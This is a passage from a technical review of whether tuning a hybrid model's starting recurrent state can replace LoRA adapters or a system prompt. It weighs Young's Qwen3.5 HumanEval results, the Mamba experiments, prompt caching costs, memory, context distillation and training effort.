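$$W_S\,\widehat W_{\text{in}}=W_S^\star W_{\text{in}}^\star .$$

Because $W_S$ has fewer rows than columns, the equation has a solution whenever those rows are linearly independent. Retraining the projection can therefore do anything that retraining the three matrices can. The proof covers a simplified layer and allows any change to the projection, whereas the changes a rank-8 adapter can make are much more restricted. The proof also leaves out the trained decay rates, which no change to the projection can replace.

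Tuning the starting state changes none of these matrices, so the layer still writes to and reads from its state by its original rules, and the trained content fades as the model processes more text. With thousands of training examples per task, a method that can change those rules should do better, and on Mamba it did.

### Forty-eight programming solutions

Young found the opposite on Qwen3.5-4B, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests that check each answer. Young used the first 80 problems for training and the other 84 for evaluation. The untuned model attempted the training problems, and Young kept at most one passing solution per problem, about 48 in all. Young then trained a starting state and LoRA adapters on these solutions, with ten runs for each method using different random seeds.

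The untuned model solved 48.8 per cent of the evaluation problems at the first attempt. Tuning the starting state raised this to 72.2 per cent, and the best LoRA configuration raised it to 61.5 per cent. These rates correspond to about 41, 61 and 52 of the 84 problems.

| Method | Trained numbers | Average change, points | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 12.6M | +23.6 | 1.7 |
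| LoRA, rank 24 | 4.7M | +12.7 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 48 | 9.4M | +2.1 | 17.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 12.6M | −15.5 | 18.9 |

The difference between the starting state and rank-24 LoRA is highly significant ($p<0.001$), but the test behind that figure treats only the training runs as random. All of them used the same 84 problems. If those problems are a sample of the programming tasks someone might care about, a score of 72.2 per cent has a standard error of

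$$\sqrt{\frac{0.722\times0.278}{84}}\approx0.049,$$

or about five percentage points, nearly three times the spread between runs. The result shows that the starting state reliably beats this LoRA configuration on these problems. How large the gap would be on other problems is much less certain.

State tuning's small spread between runs may also be partly luck. Young presents the spread of 1.7 points, against 5.1 for LoRA, as an advantage. But when Young trained the starting state ten more times for the comparison with state-offset tuning, the standard deviation was 4.0, while the average gain was almost the same.

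### What the state learned

The untuned model wrote the training solutions itself, so training could only make it write such solutions more often. This fits Young's finding that the untuned model solved 69.4 per cent of the problems when given ten attempts at each, close to the share that the tuned model solved in one attempt.

However, greater reliability can't fully explain the improvement. With ten attempts, the state-tuned model solved 88.5 per cent of the problems, so it must have solved some that the untuned model had failed ten times. The LoRA model did better than the untuned model with one attempt but slightly worse with ten, solving 66.7 per cent. The adapter seems to have made the answers more uniform without helping the model solve a wider range of problems. These figures come from three runs per method.

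Tuning the state on ten solutions brought an average gain of 25.4 points, while 25 and 50 solutions each brought 22.6, again over three runs for each size. Since more examples didn't help, whatever the state learned must be simple enough to pick up from ten short programs. It could be a better way of beginning or laying out an answer, which would fit the finding that most of the corrected answers diverged at their first character.

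Qwen3.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but Young switched this off. Before tuning, the 9-billion-parameter version solved only 32.1 per cent of the problems, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter version. Tuning raised this to 76.1 per cent. Young says the starting score was low because switching reasoning off harms the larger model more. If so, part of the 44-point gain only recovers performance lost by switching reasoning off. The paper has no scores with reasoning on, so the size of that part is unknown.

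It also has no prompting baseline, which is the most serious omission for the shop. If many of the untuned model's answers fail because they start badly, telling the model to return only the completed function might fix some of them without any training, as might including a few of the 48 solutions in the context as examples.

Another baseline would be to run the example solutions through the model and save the resulting state. According to Young, Pióro and colleagues did something similar with a version of Mamba in *State Soup* (2024). They found that the saved states clustered by task and that mixing them improved the model's performance. If a saved state did as well as a trained one on HumanEval, gradient descent would be unnecessary. The case for training would be much stronger than it is now if both the prompt and the saved state did much worse than the trained state.

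### Whether LoRA had a fair test

On Qwen3.5-4B, Young's LoRA adapters changed only the attention matrices, which exist in 8 of the 32 layers, and left the recurrent layers and all the feed-forward blocks unchanged. Evidence conflicts on whether this choice held LoRA back. Thinking Machines Lab found attention-only adapters inferior on a Transformer, but Borobia and colleagues found them slightly better than the alternatives on a smaller Qwen3.5.

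In the experiment on Falcon-H1-7B, LoRA changed more of the model, with adapters on both the attention matrices and the input projection of the recurrent branch in every layer. The untuned model solved 40.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 71.8 per cent with a tuned state and 71.4 per cent with LoRA, so the two methods differed by a third of a problem on average. LoRA may match state tuning when it is applied throughout the model, or state tuning may be less effective in Falcon-H1, but three runs of each method are too few to tell which. Young therefore claims only that state tuning is competitive on this model.

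State tuning on Falcon-H1 also needed its own scaling constant. The value that worked for Qwen3.5 gave a gain of only 8.3 points, and trying others raised the gain to 31.3. The paper splits HumanEval into training and evaluation problems and mentions no third set for choosing settings, so the constant was probably chosen on the same problems used for the final score. The LoRA configuration, the best of four, may have been chosen that way too.

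Young argues that the number of trained parameters alone can't explain why the state did better than LoRA on Qwen3.5. The state had almost three times as many as the rank-24 adapter, but the table also includes two larger adapters. At rank 64, LoRA has exactly as many trained parameters as the state, yet eight of its ten runs left the model worse than before. Young takes this pattern as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its few training examples too closely.

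The larger adapters may instead have failed because their learning rate was far too high. Young kept it at 0.0005 for every rank and set LoRA's constant $\alpha$ to twice the rank, so the layer always added $2BA$. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms. The training algorithm, Adam, changes each entry of $A$ and $B$ by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the rank. If the terms change the weights in similar directions, a rank-64 adapter can therefore change them up to $64/24\approx2.7$ times as fast as a rank-24 one.

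Some of the LoRA runs seem to have suffered more from excessive changes to the weights than from overfitting. One rank-48 run ended at 4.8 per cent, or 4 problems out of 84. The least successful rank-24 run failed 14 problems that the untuned model had solved. Its net gain was three problems, so it must have solved 17 new ones. One run that tuned the starting state solved 23 new problems and failed four that the untuned model had solved. A lower learning rate, or fewer than 50 training steps, might have let LoRA keep more of its gains. Lee and colleagues' review showed that untuned learning rates have often distorted comparisons between adapters, and the same could be true of this comparison.

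The control therefore doesn't settle the objection about parameters. Rank-24 LoRA is a better baseline because Young tried two learning rates for it, but it still scored almost eleven points lower than the tuned state. Repeating the comparison with several learning rates at each rank, and with adapters on the feed-forward blocks, would show how much of that gap is due to LoRA itself. Young worked alone on a personal budget and describes the work as a small-data study. Its only central claim is that the state beats the main LoRA baseline on Qwen3.5-4B and HumanEval.

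### Mathematics, databases and a Transformer

HumanEval has been public for years, so its problems may have been in Qwen3.5's training data. To address this concern, Young reports results on two mathematics benchmarks. A tuned state raised the score on MATH-500 by 4.8 points over eight runs and on GSM8K by 2.8 points over ten, and both gains were statistically significant. Recalling memorised HumanEval solutions wouldn't help with mathematics, so memorisation can't be the only reason that state tuning raises scores.

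These gains are much smaller than the one on programming, and they are little help in choosing between methods because the paper gives no LoRA scores for either benchmark. Young calls them cross-domain transfer, but doesn't make clear whether one state trained on programs produced them or each benchmark had its own state. On Spider, the score didn't change at any of the five scaling constants, each tested once, and the paper gives no LoRA score there either.

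As another control, to examine the role of recurrence, Young applied prefix tuning to Qwen2.5-3B, a pure Transformer, using 30 virtual tokens, three learning rates and three seeds. All nine runs lowered the HumanEval score, by 13.9 points on average. Young considers this consistent with recurrence playing a key part in the success of state tuning.

The comparison changes too many things at once to support much of a conclusion. The Transformer is a different model from an earlier generation. Prefix tuning also adds thirty entries to the cache, which disturb the model even before training because they take a share of the attention. A starting state of zeros does not have this effect, and 48 examples may be too few to correct it. An adapter trained on the same Transformer would have shown whether the model could learn from these examples at all. Prefix tuning on Qwen3.5 itself would have been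 a closer control, similar to Kang and colleagues' experiment, which trained prefixes and starting states on the same Mamba models.

### Music and RWKV-7

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier also used little data. They tuned the starting state of a 38-million-parameter music model on 99 songs, and 28 listeners preferred what it produced from the tuned state. Learning the style of a small collection is closer to learning the shop's formal register than solving programming problems is, but results from a melody model about a hundredth the size of Qwen3.5-4B are weak evidence about a shop assistant.

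Young reports that Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier found state tuning competitive with low-rank LoRA but more variable from run to run. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, doesn't report this. Young cites the paper under a different title, so the finding may come from a revision. If the finding is correct, it conflicts with Young's own result on Qwen3.5, where LoRA was more variable.

Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that their RWKV-7 scores are invalid. Even if the scores were valid, they couldn't show how state tuning compares with LoRA, because there is no LoRA baseline.

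### Does the shape of the state explain the disagreement?

Young argues that Mamba-1's state, with 16 independent numbers per channel, holds too little information for starting-state tuning to compete with LoRA, while the matrix-valued states of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet hold enough.

The two kinds of state are less distinct than they sound. In a Mamba-1 layer, each of the many channels has 16 numbers, and together these also form a matrix. "Diagonal" describes how those numbers decay, each at its own rate. Galim and colleagues point out that Mamba-2 simplifies this rule further, to a single number. So the entries in its state interact no more than Mamba-1's do as the state evolves. Of the three designs, only Gated DeltaNet mixes the entries, through its erasure step. Mamba-2 does have more entries than Mamba-1. A full starting state amounts to 1.84 per cent of the parameter count in the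 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, against 0.23 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba-1.

So the hypothesis makes most sense as a claim about size, which the experiments on Mamba-2 can test. Kang and colleagues trained starting states on Mamba-2 as well as Mamba-1, although Young describes their work as limited to Mamba-1. The table lists their Mamba-2 results for starting states beside their LoRA results and those of Galim and colleagues, who used half the LoRA rank.

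| Method on Mamba-2 | Spider accuracy, 1.3B | DART METEOR, 130M |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 54.3 | 65.3 |
| LoRA in the module, rank 16 | 45.4 | 70.3 |
| LoRA in the module, rank 8 | 54.1 | 64.2 |
| LoRA on all parts, rank 8 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

The tuned starting state scored clearly higher than the rank-16 adapter on Spider and clearly lower on DART. It nearly matched the rank-8 adapter in the same module on both tasks. It seems unlikely that doubling the rank alone lowered LoRA's score by nine points on Spider and raised it by six on DART, so chance or a poorly chosen learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference. The larger state may have made starting-state tuning more competitive with LoRA inside the module, but LoRA on the whole model still did better on both tasks.

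Kang and colleagues' results for the offset are also evidence against size as the explanation. When they built the Mamba-2 offset from two thin matrices, with about a fifth as many trained numbers, accuracy on Spider rose from 58.5 to 60.5, the SAMSum score rose from 48.8 to 50.4, and the DART score barely changed. The extra numbers brought no benefit in this case, although an offset and a starting state act differently.

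Young's own results on four sizes of Qwen3.5 show that the state's capacity can't be the only factor:

| Model | Numbers in the starting state | Untuned score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.7M | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.7M | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.6M | 48.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6M | 32.1% | 76.1% |

The two smallest models have states of the same size, but state tuning added 19.0 points to one model's score and 2.6 to the other's, and the smaller gain is uncertain. The two largest models also have states of the same size, and their gains differ by about 20 points. A state can only steer a model towards programs that the model's weights enable it to write, so differences in the weights presumably explain the differences in gains.

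One experiment that needs little compute would test the hypothesis on Qwen3.5-4B by restricting each starting matrix to rank 1, then 4, then 16, and training on the same 48 solutions. If the gain appeared only at high rank, the capacity of a full matrix would matter. If rank 1 gave most of the gain, which the success with ten examples makes plausible, something other than that capacity would have to explain it. A more conclusive test would need more compute. It would train several small models that differ only in state size, then compare state tuning with a well-tuned LoRA on each.

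The amount of training data could also explain the disagreement. Young used about 48 examples, while the Mamba experiments used thousands. A starting state might do better than LoRA when examples are scarce, because it is less able to damage the model, and worse when there are enough to train an adapter properly. The GLUE results don't show this trend. The starting state trailed LoRA by an average of 6.5 points on the three tasks with the fewest examples, and by 1.7 on the other four. But the smallest of those tasks has 2,490 training examples, about fifty times as many as Young used, so any advantage with very small datasets could have disappeared by that size. Training both methods on one hybrid with 50, 500 and 5,000 examples would show whether the better method changes with the amount of data, and where. With 2,000 sample replies, the shop would have nearly as much data as the smallest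 GLUE task, where LoRA scored 70.4 and the starting state 66.8.

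## What each method costs in context, memory and speed

Accuracy alone doesn't settle the choice between a tuned state and an adapter, so context, memory and speed may decide it. The first premise in the argument for state tuning is that a system prompt occupies context on every call. This is true, but "occupies context" can mean four things. A prompt takes up part of the window, needs computation to read, uses memory while the conversation lasts, and adds instructions that compete with one another for the model's attention. These effects differ greatly in size, and software can reduce some of them without removing the prompt.

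The shop's four instructions come to fewer than a hundred tokens. The examples below assume a prompt that has grown to 2,000 tokens.

### Share of the window

The shop's 2,000-token prompt would take up little of a large context window. It would fill 0.2 per cent of the 1,050,000 tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and 0.8 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's 262,144. If an operator limits the window to 8,192 tokens to save memory on a small device, the share rises to 24 per cent, and long conversations will run out of room noticeably sooner.

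Instructions can also make up much of a short prompt. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) runs Qwen3.5-4B on a phone as an agent that reads the screen and chooses the next tap. The agent's text prompts average 648 tokens, half of them fixed rules. These rules stayed in the prompt even after the model was trained with LoRA on examples of the task, so training a behaviour into the weights doesn't automatically free the context.

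Some of the fixed text in a prompt has little to do with behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the standard set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, more than three times the length of the shop's prompt. Tuning a state to replace the shop's instructions would not remove those tokens.

### Reading the prompt

The model has to process every token of the prompt before it can reply. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip, Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.30 milliseconds per token, plus 86 milliseconds for each pass through the model. At that rate, the shop's prompt would delay the first word of a reply by about 2.7 seconds. A data-centre processor is far faster, but a busy service repeats the work for every customer.

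Prefix caching avoids most of the repetition. In an attention layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can save the keys and values for those tokens from the first request and reuse them for the second. The match has to start at the first token. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* guide gives the order as tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages. If the shop put the current time at the top of its prompt, the server would have to process every later token again whenever the time changed.

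Model developers charge much less for cached tokens. The table gives late-2026 prices, in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic, OpenAI (its *Flagship models* price list) and Google. The last two columns give the cost of reading the shop's prompt in 1,000 calls, excluding charges for cache writes and storage.

| Model | Input | Cached input | 1,000 calls, uncached | 1,000 calls, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
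| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 16.00 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 20.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

On Claude Sonnet 5.5, a reply of 100 tokens costs a tenth of a cent. Reading the prompt costs four times as much as the reply without caching and a fifth as much with it. Comparing a tuned state with an uncached prompt is therefore likely to exaggerate the saving from tuning.

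The discount depends on traffic, because saved entries expire. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to save a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Suppose six customers each send one message, ten minutes apart. On Sonnet 5.5, reading the prompt six times without caching costs 2.4 cents. A five-minute cache expires before the next customer arrives, so it raises the total to 3 cents. A one-hour cache costs 0.8 cents to write and 0.02 cents for each of the five later reads, or 0.9 cents in all. Google charges for storage separately, at 50 cents per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and will double all of that model's prices on 1 January 2027.

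Caching does not free any of the context window, because the saved entries still take up 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's pricing also counts cached tokens as part of a request's length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached ones.

### Why recurrent layers are harder to cache

Prefix caching works less well in models with recurrent layers, because the server can cut an attention cache back to an earlier token but can't do the same with a recurrent state. The server instead needs a checkpoint, a copy of the state saved at or before the point where two prompts diverge. If the prompts share their first 350 tokens and the last usable checkpoint is at token 300, the model has to process 50 shared tokens again.

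Checkpoints are too large to save at every token. For Qwen3.5-4B, Liu and colleagues give the size of one as about 49 MiB (51 million bytes), roughly 1,500 times the size of the attention entries for a single token. By default, the serving program SGLang saves a checkpoint every 8,192 tokens and another at the end of each request. The shop's prompt ends long before token 8,192, and the checkpoint at the end of a request also covers the customer's own words, so the next customer's request can't reuse either one. SGLang can save checkpoints more often only by reading prompts in smaller pieces. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the wait for the first word of a reply to a new prompt rose by 87 per cent.

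Liu and colleagues cite an April 2026 bug report about vLLM, another serving program, that describes prefix caching as completely ineffective for Qwen3.5 on prompts of fewer than 528 tokens. The shop's original four sentences would have been well below that length. In July the developers added support for partial matches in hybrid models, which may have helped.

Chen and colleagues show that the position of a checkpoint affects how much of a prompt the model must reprocess. They started from llama.cpp, which places checkpoints for ordinary chat, where each request continues the previous one. Their phone agent instead rewrites its recent history at every step, so consecutive prompts diverge after about 360 to 400 tokens. With the standard checkpoints, the model reprocessed an average of 111 shared tokens per request, which took about 140 milliseconds. Tandem avoids most of this reprocessing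 by saving a checkpoint where consecutive prompts diverge.

An operator can run a fixed system prompt once, save the recurrent state and the attention entries at its last token, and start every conversation from that copy.

Liu and colleagues' SuffixReplay saves some of the inputs to the recurrent layers instead of checkpoints. It rebuilds a state by processing only a recent stretch of those inputs, on the assumption that earlier ones have little remaining effect. The two Qwen models tested retained more than 99 per cent of their average quality on long-document tasks. That result is awkward for state tuning, because a tuned state comes before the first token and the rebuilt state leaves out its direct contribution. It doesn't prove that tuned states have no lasting effect, since the saved inputs can carry traces of the starting state from lower layers, and the attention layers may have been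 enough for these tasks on their own. Still, an operator who combines a tuned state with this kind of cache should check that the tuned behaviour survives.

### Memory for each conversation

The size of an attention cache in bytes is

$$M=2\,L\,H\,d\,b\,T .$$

Here $L$ is the number of attention layers and $T$ the number of tokens. Each layer has $H$ sets of keys and values, with $d$ numbers in each key and each value, and $b$ is the number of bytes per number. The factor 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. In Qwen3.5-4B, $L=8$, $Hd=1{,}024$ and $b=2$, which gives 32 KiB per token, the figure that Chen and colleagues report. The shop's prompt therefore takes up

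$$2{,}000\times32\text{ KiB}=62.5\text{ MiB}.$$

The recurrent state takes up 50.25 MiB whether the prompt has two tokens or 200,000. The state matrices of the 24 recurrent layers use 48 MiB of that, and the rest is memory for the convolution over recent tokens. The attention cache for a prompt of about 1,600 tokens is as large as the whole state. If all 32 layers used attention of the same size, the shop's prompt would need 250 MiB of cache. The hybrid model needs a quarter of that.

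A tuned state adds nothing to this memory because it only replaces the zeros already there. Young reports that the file is about 48 MB, and the operator needs one copy per behaviour, however many customers are talking to the assistant.

With 100 conversations open at once, the recurrent states occupy 4.9 GiB whichever method the shop uses. Storing a separate copy of the prompt's attention entries for each conversation would add 6.1 GiB. But these entries are the same for every customer, so serving software that supports sharing can store them once, adding only 62.5 MiB in total. The recurrent states can't be shared because each conversation overwrites its own.

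The model also has to read the prompt's entries for every token it writes, even if they came from a cache. In the phone experiment, the processor reads 2.9 GB of weights per token in ordinary use. The prompt's entries add 62.5 MiB, or about 2 per cent, so a prompt of this length slows a single reply only slightly. A processor handling many conversations at once reads the weights once for all of them, so the time it spends on caches and states matters more.

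Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SINKSTATE*, try to reduce the part of this traffic caused by recurrent states, which current serving systems read and rewrite in full at every token. They found that in several hybrids, 2 to 16 of a state's components, out of as many as 128, were enough to reproduce 99 per cent of its output. Their system keeps the large components and discards any below a set fraction of the largest. It cut the peak memory for states by a factor of 1.9 on average and made decoding 1.25 times as fast, while accuracy held up. This compression is riskier for a tuned state. If the state works through a slight bias, as Young proposes, the system might discard that bias along with other small components. Jiang and colleagues tested ordinary models, whose states start from zeros, so their accuracy results may not apply to tuned states.

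### Running adapters

Young's comparison table lists the run-time overhead of state tuning as "None" and that of LoRA as "Merge". The operator merges an adapter once, before any customer arrives, and this doesn't slow the model, so for a shop with one assistant neither method has a running cost. (State-offset tuning does, at every token.)

When one server has to provide many behaviours, separate LoRA adapters take much less memory than merged copies of the model. A merged copy of Qwen3.5-4B takes up about 8 GB at two bytes per weight, so a hundred would need about 800 GB. Young's rank-24 adapters have 4.7 million parameters each, so a hundred separate adapter files would need less than 1 GB.

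A server can run separate adapters efficiently by grouping requests for different behaviours into one batch. It multiplies all the incoming vectors by the shared weight matrix at once, then adds the output of each request's own $A$ and $B$. The rank-24 adapter adds only about 0.1 per cent to the arithmetic. The practical overhead is larger because the server must fetch each adapter from memory and run many small multiplications, which use a graphics processor inefficiently.

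Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *S-LoRA*. Their system keeps all the adapters in ordinary memory, copies only those that current requests need to the graphics processor, and uses special routines to process adapters of different ranks in one batch. It could serve thousands of adapters from one graphics processor, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM's basic LoRA support at the time. Serving many adapters at once is now a standard feature, and Thinking Machines Lab names vLLM and SGLang among the programs that offer it.

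A server can process conversations with different tuned states in the same batch without special routines, because every conversation already has its own state. For example, it can start one conversation from the kettle shop's file and another from a bookshop's. This is an advantage over separate LoRA adapters, but a small one now that LoRA software is mature.

The table compares the methods on Qwen3.5-4B. The sizes assume two bytes per number for LoRA and four for the tuned state.

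| Method | Storage per behaviour | Extra memory per conversation | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token prompt | a few KB of text, or about 113 MiB as a saved cache | 62.5 MiB, unless shared | attention to 2,000 more entries |
| Tuned state | 48 MiB | none | none |
| Merged LoRA | about 8 GB | none | none |
| Separate LoRA, rank 24 | about 9 MiB | none | small extra multiplications |

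Assistants with different prompts can share a saved cache of the same document, an advantage that the table doesn't show. Suppose a company runs three assistants that behave differently but all need the same 50,000-token catalogue. If the catalogue comes before the instructions, one cache of about 1.5 GiB serves all three. An adapter or a tuned state changes the keys and values that the model computes from the catalogue, so each assistant needs a separate cache. For this company, replacing three short prompts with tuned states would increase both memory use and reading time.

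### More instructions, more failures

The remaining cost concerns quality. Harada and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Curse of Instructions* with up to ten instructions at a time, each of which a program could check. GPT-4o followed all ten in 15 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 44 per cent. If a model follows each of $n$ instructions with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability

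$$P(\text{all } n)=p^{\,n}.$$

Harada and colleagues found that this formula fitted their results well. It implies that GPT-4o followed a single instruction about 83 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 92 per cent.

This decline also occurs when the rules come from an adapter or a tuned state. A model that obeys each of 50 rules 99 per cent of the time will obey all of them in only 61 per cent of replies. A longer prompt adds to the decline only if $p$ itself falls as the list grows.

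Models follow a smaller share of their instructions when the list is long enough. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing particular words, with each required word as a separate instruction. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68 per cent. Models also tended to favour earlier instructions.

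Both experiments used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages are probably too low for current systems. Requiring a word is also easier to check than requiring honesty about uncertainty, and writing a business report with 500 compulsory words is an unusual task. Whether the shop has four instructions or forty, the results are a reason to delete rules that do nothing. They are a weaker reason to give up prompts, because there is no comparable measurement of how many behaviours one adapter or one tuned state can hold before those behaviours interfere with each other.

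These scores also measure only missed instructions, not whether a long prompt leads to worse answers about kettles. The shop could test this by asking the same customer questions with the full prompt and with only the instructions relevant to each question, then grading the answers on their facts alone.

### Keeping the effect without the tokens

Context distillation, which Wallace and colleagues used to train the instruction hierarchy, can also remove a prompt's running cost. The model with the prompt $c$ acts as a teacher, and the model without it learns to give the same probabilities:

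$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,p_{\phi}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $x$ is a customer's message, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far and $\theta$ stands for the original weights. Distillation is a way to choose the training target, so it works whether the trained numbers $\phi$ are all the weights, a LoRA adapter or a starting state. The shop would need a collection of customer messages and a prompt that already works, but it wouldn't have to write example replies by hand. Any fault in the prompted replies would pass into the trained version.

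Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt was about 4,600 words of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which took up much of the context window of models at the time. The distilled models did about as well on the paper's evaluations as models that read the prompt. The prompt described a general character, so the result is better evidence that distillation can teach the shop's disposition than that it can teach a specific fact such as its closing time.

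Another option is to keep a cache but make it much smaller. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) do this for long documents in *Cartridges*. They freeze the model's weights and train a short set of keys and values to replace the entries the document would have produced:

1. The model reads parts of the document and generates conversations about them, with questions, answers and summaries.
2. The model with the document in its context supplies the target probabilities for these conversations.
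3. Training adjusts the short cache until the model gives similar probabilities with the cache alone.

Training the cache on generated conversations was necessary, because a cache trained only to predict the document's own text did worse than putting the document in the context. With the conversations, the cache matched the full document while using 38.6 times less memory, and the server could handle 26.4 times as much traffic.

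At the same ratio, the shop's 2,000-token prompt would shrink to about 52 entries, or 1.6 MiB. But the ratio comes from long documents, which contain more repetition than a list of rules. A cache trained to match closely on average could still get one number wrong, and the shop needs 18:00 to be exact.

The training is also slow. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of it with direct calculation. The method chooses a smaller set of keys and values that gives nearly the same attention outputs as the full cache. On some datasets, this made the cache up to 50 times smaller in seconds, with little loss of quality.

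A trained cache takes the same form as a tuned prefix and works in a pure Transformer. Young's attempt at prefix tuning made a Transformer worse, but it trained only on 48 programming solutions. *Cartridges* shows that trained entries can do much better when the targets come from the model with a real text in its context. A model therefore doesn't need a recurrent state to save the context that a prompt would take up. In a hybrid, an operator could distil the prompt into both a starting state and a few dozen attention entries, which would preserve some of the exact lookup that is lost with a starting state alone.

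## What it takes to add, change or combine behaviours

State tuning and LoRA both need a training run for each behaviour. The second premise in the argument for state tuning, that LoRA needs these runs, therefore favours state tuning only if its own runs use far fewer resources. So far the measured difference is small.

### The cost of one training run

Young trained a starting state and a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B on an Nvidia A10G, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The state took about three minutes and the adapter about five. State tuning finished sooner only because it used 20 steps and LoRA used 50. If training accounts for most of the time, each step took about nine seconds for the state and six for the adapter, so 20 steps of LoRA would have taken about two minutes.

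Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier report similar training times for their small music model on an RTX 4090. Tuning the state took about four minutes. Training a rank-4 adapter, which has slightly more trained parameters, took 4.5 minutes, and training a rank-32 adapter took six.

The two methods also need similar amounts of memory. RWKV's fine-tuning page gives these figures for an RTX 4090, in gigabytes:

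| Model | State tuning, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 16-bit weights | State tuning, 4-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 0.1B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| RWKV-7 0.4B | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| RWKV-7 2.9B | 8.2 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

State tuning and LoRA both load the whole model, which takes 5.8 GB for 2.9 billion weights at two bytes each, and both pass the error back through all the layers. LoRA also keeps the inputs to each adapted matrix and the gradients for the adapter, which probably explains most of the remaining difference in memory use. The gap is wider on the older 7-billion-parameter RWKV-6, where state tuning takes 18.1 GB and LoRA takes 23.7 GB. On a 24 GB card, only state tuning may leave room for larger batches.

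State tuning can work with very little data. Young found gains with only ten programming solutions, but results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points compared with 3.2 for 25 solutions. Young therefore recommends 25 for stable gains. There is no comparable set of tests for LoRA, so nobody knows whether an adapter would need more data.

State tuning doesn't seem to need verified solutions any more than LoRA does. Its loss function doesn't check correctness, and the sample data in RWKV's state-tuning tutorial are texts full of emoji, which have nothing to verify. Young describes the need for verified solutions as a disadvantage of state tuning that LoRA doesn't share, but trained the LoRA adapters on the same verified solutions. Bad examples would presumably harm either method.

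For the kitchen shop, these differences are small compared with the time needed to prepare examples. If someone needs four minutes to write and check each sample reply, 25 replies take 100 minutes, and the choice of method changes the total by about two minutes. Finding good settings takes longer than a single run. LoRA needs a suitable learning rate, and state tuning also needs a scaling constant. On Qwen3.5-4B, Young found that any constant from 0.03 to 0.15 worked about equally well. On Falcon-H1, the best range was 0.6 to 0.7, and a value of 2.0 left the model worse than before tuning. The shop could probably reuse a good constant for its next behaviour on the same model, although Young chose these values using only programming problems.

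A system prompt needs no training run, but the shop still has to test it. The prompt's advantage is greater when something changes, such as the closing time. The shop can then edit the prompt and ask the model a few questions about opening hours. With a tuned state or an adapter, it has to correct the examples, train again and retest all four requirements, because the new run may have changed any of them. A prompt edit can also have side effects, as Mason found in experiments on interference between instructions, so a careful shop would repeat some of its other tests too.

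### Adding a behaviour without a training run

The shop can avoid training by running the model over a written prompt once and saving the resulting state. If the model is a hybrid, the shop also saves the attention entries. This takes seconds and needs no examples, but the shop has to repeat the process whenever the prompt changes.

Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024), in *State Soup*, tested how well such states represent tasks. They gave a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model 32 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its antonym or translating it from English to French, and saved the state. They repeated this with different examples to build a library of ten states for each of six tasks. They then gave the model two new examples of a task and searched the library for the state most similar to the resulting one. The match reliably came from the same task. A service could use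 this method to select a saved behaviour automatically.

In *DREAMSTATE*, Xiao (2026) ran a 0.1-billion-parameter RWKV-7 on prompts such as "act as a linux terminal" and plotted the resulting states. The states for technical personas clustered together, apart from those for storytellers and poets. However, the technical prompts also share words such as "terminal", "console" and "commands", so the clusters may partly reflect vocabulary. Testing prompts that describe the same persona in different words would separate the effect of persona from that of vocabulary.

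Xiao also trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to produce a starting state from a text description. The evidence that it works is a comparison of a few stories. Even if it works well, it is of little use for a single description, because running the language model over the same text produces a genuine state with little computation.

Generators are more useful for LoRA, since reading a text doesn't produce an adapter. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained one with 309 million parameters to convert documents into adapters:

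1. The frozen language model reads a document.
2. The hypernetwork converts the model's activations at each layer into a rank-8 adapter for the last matrix of that layer's feed-forward block.
3. The model answers questions with the adapter and without the document. Training adjusts the hypernetwork until the answers' probabilities match those the model gives when it can read the document.

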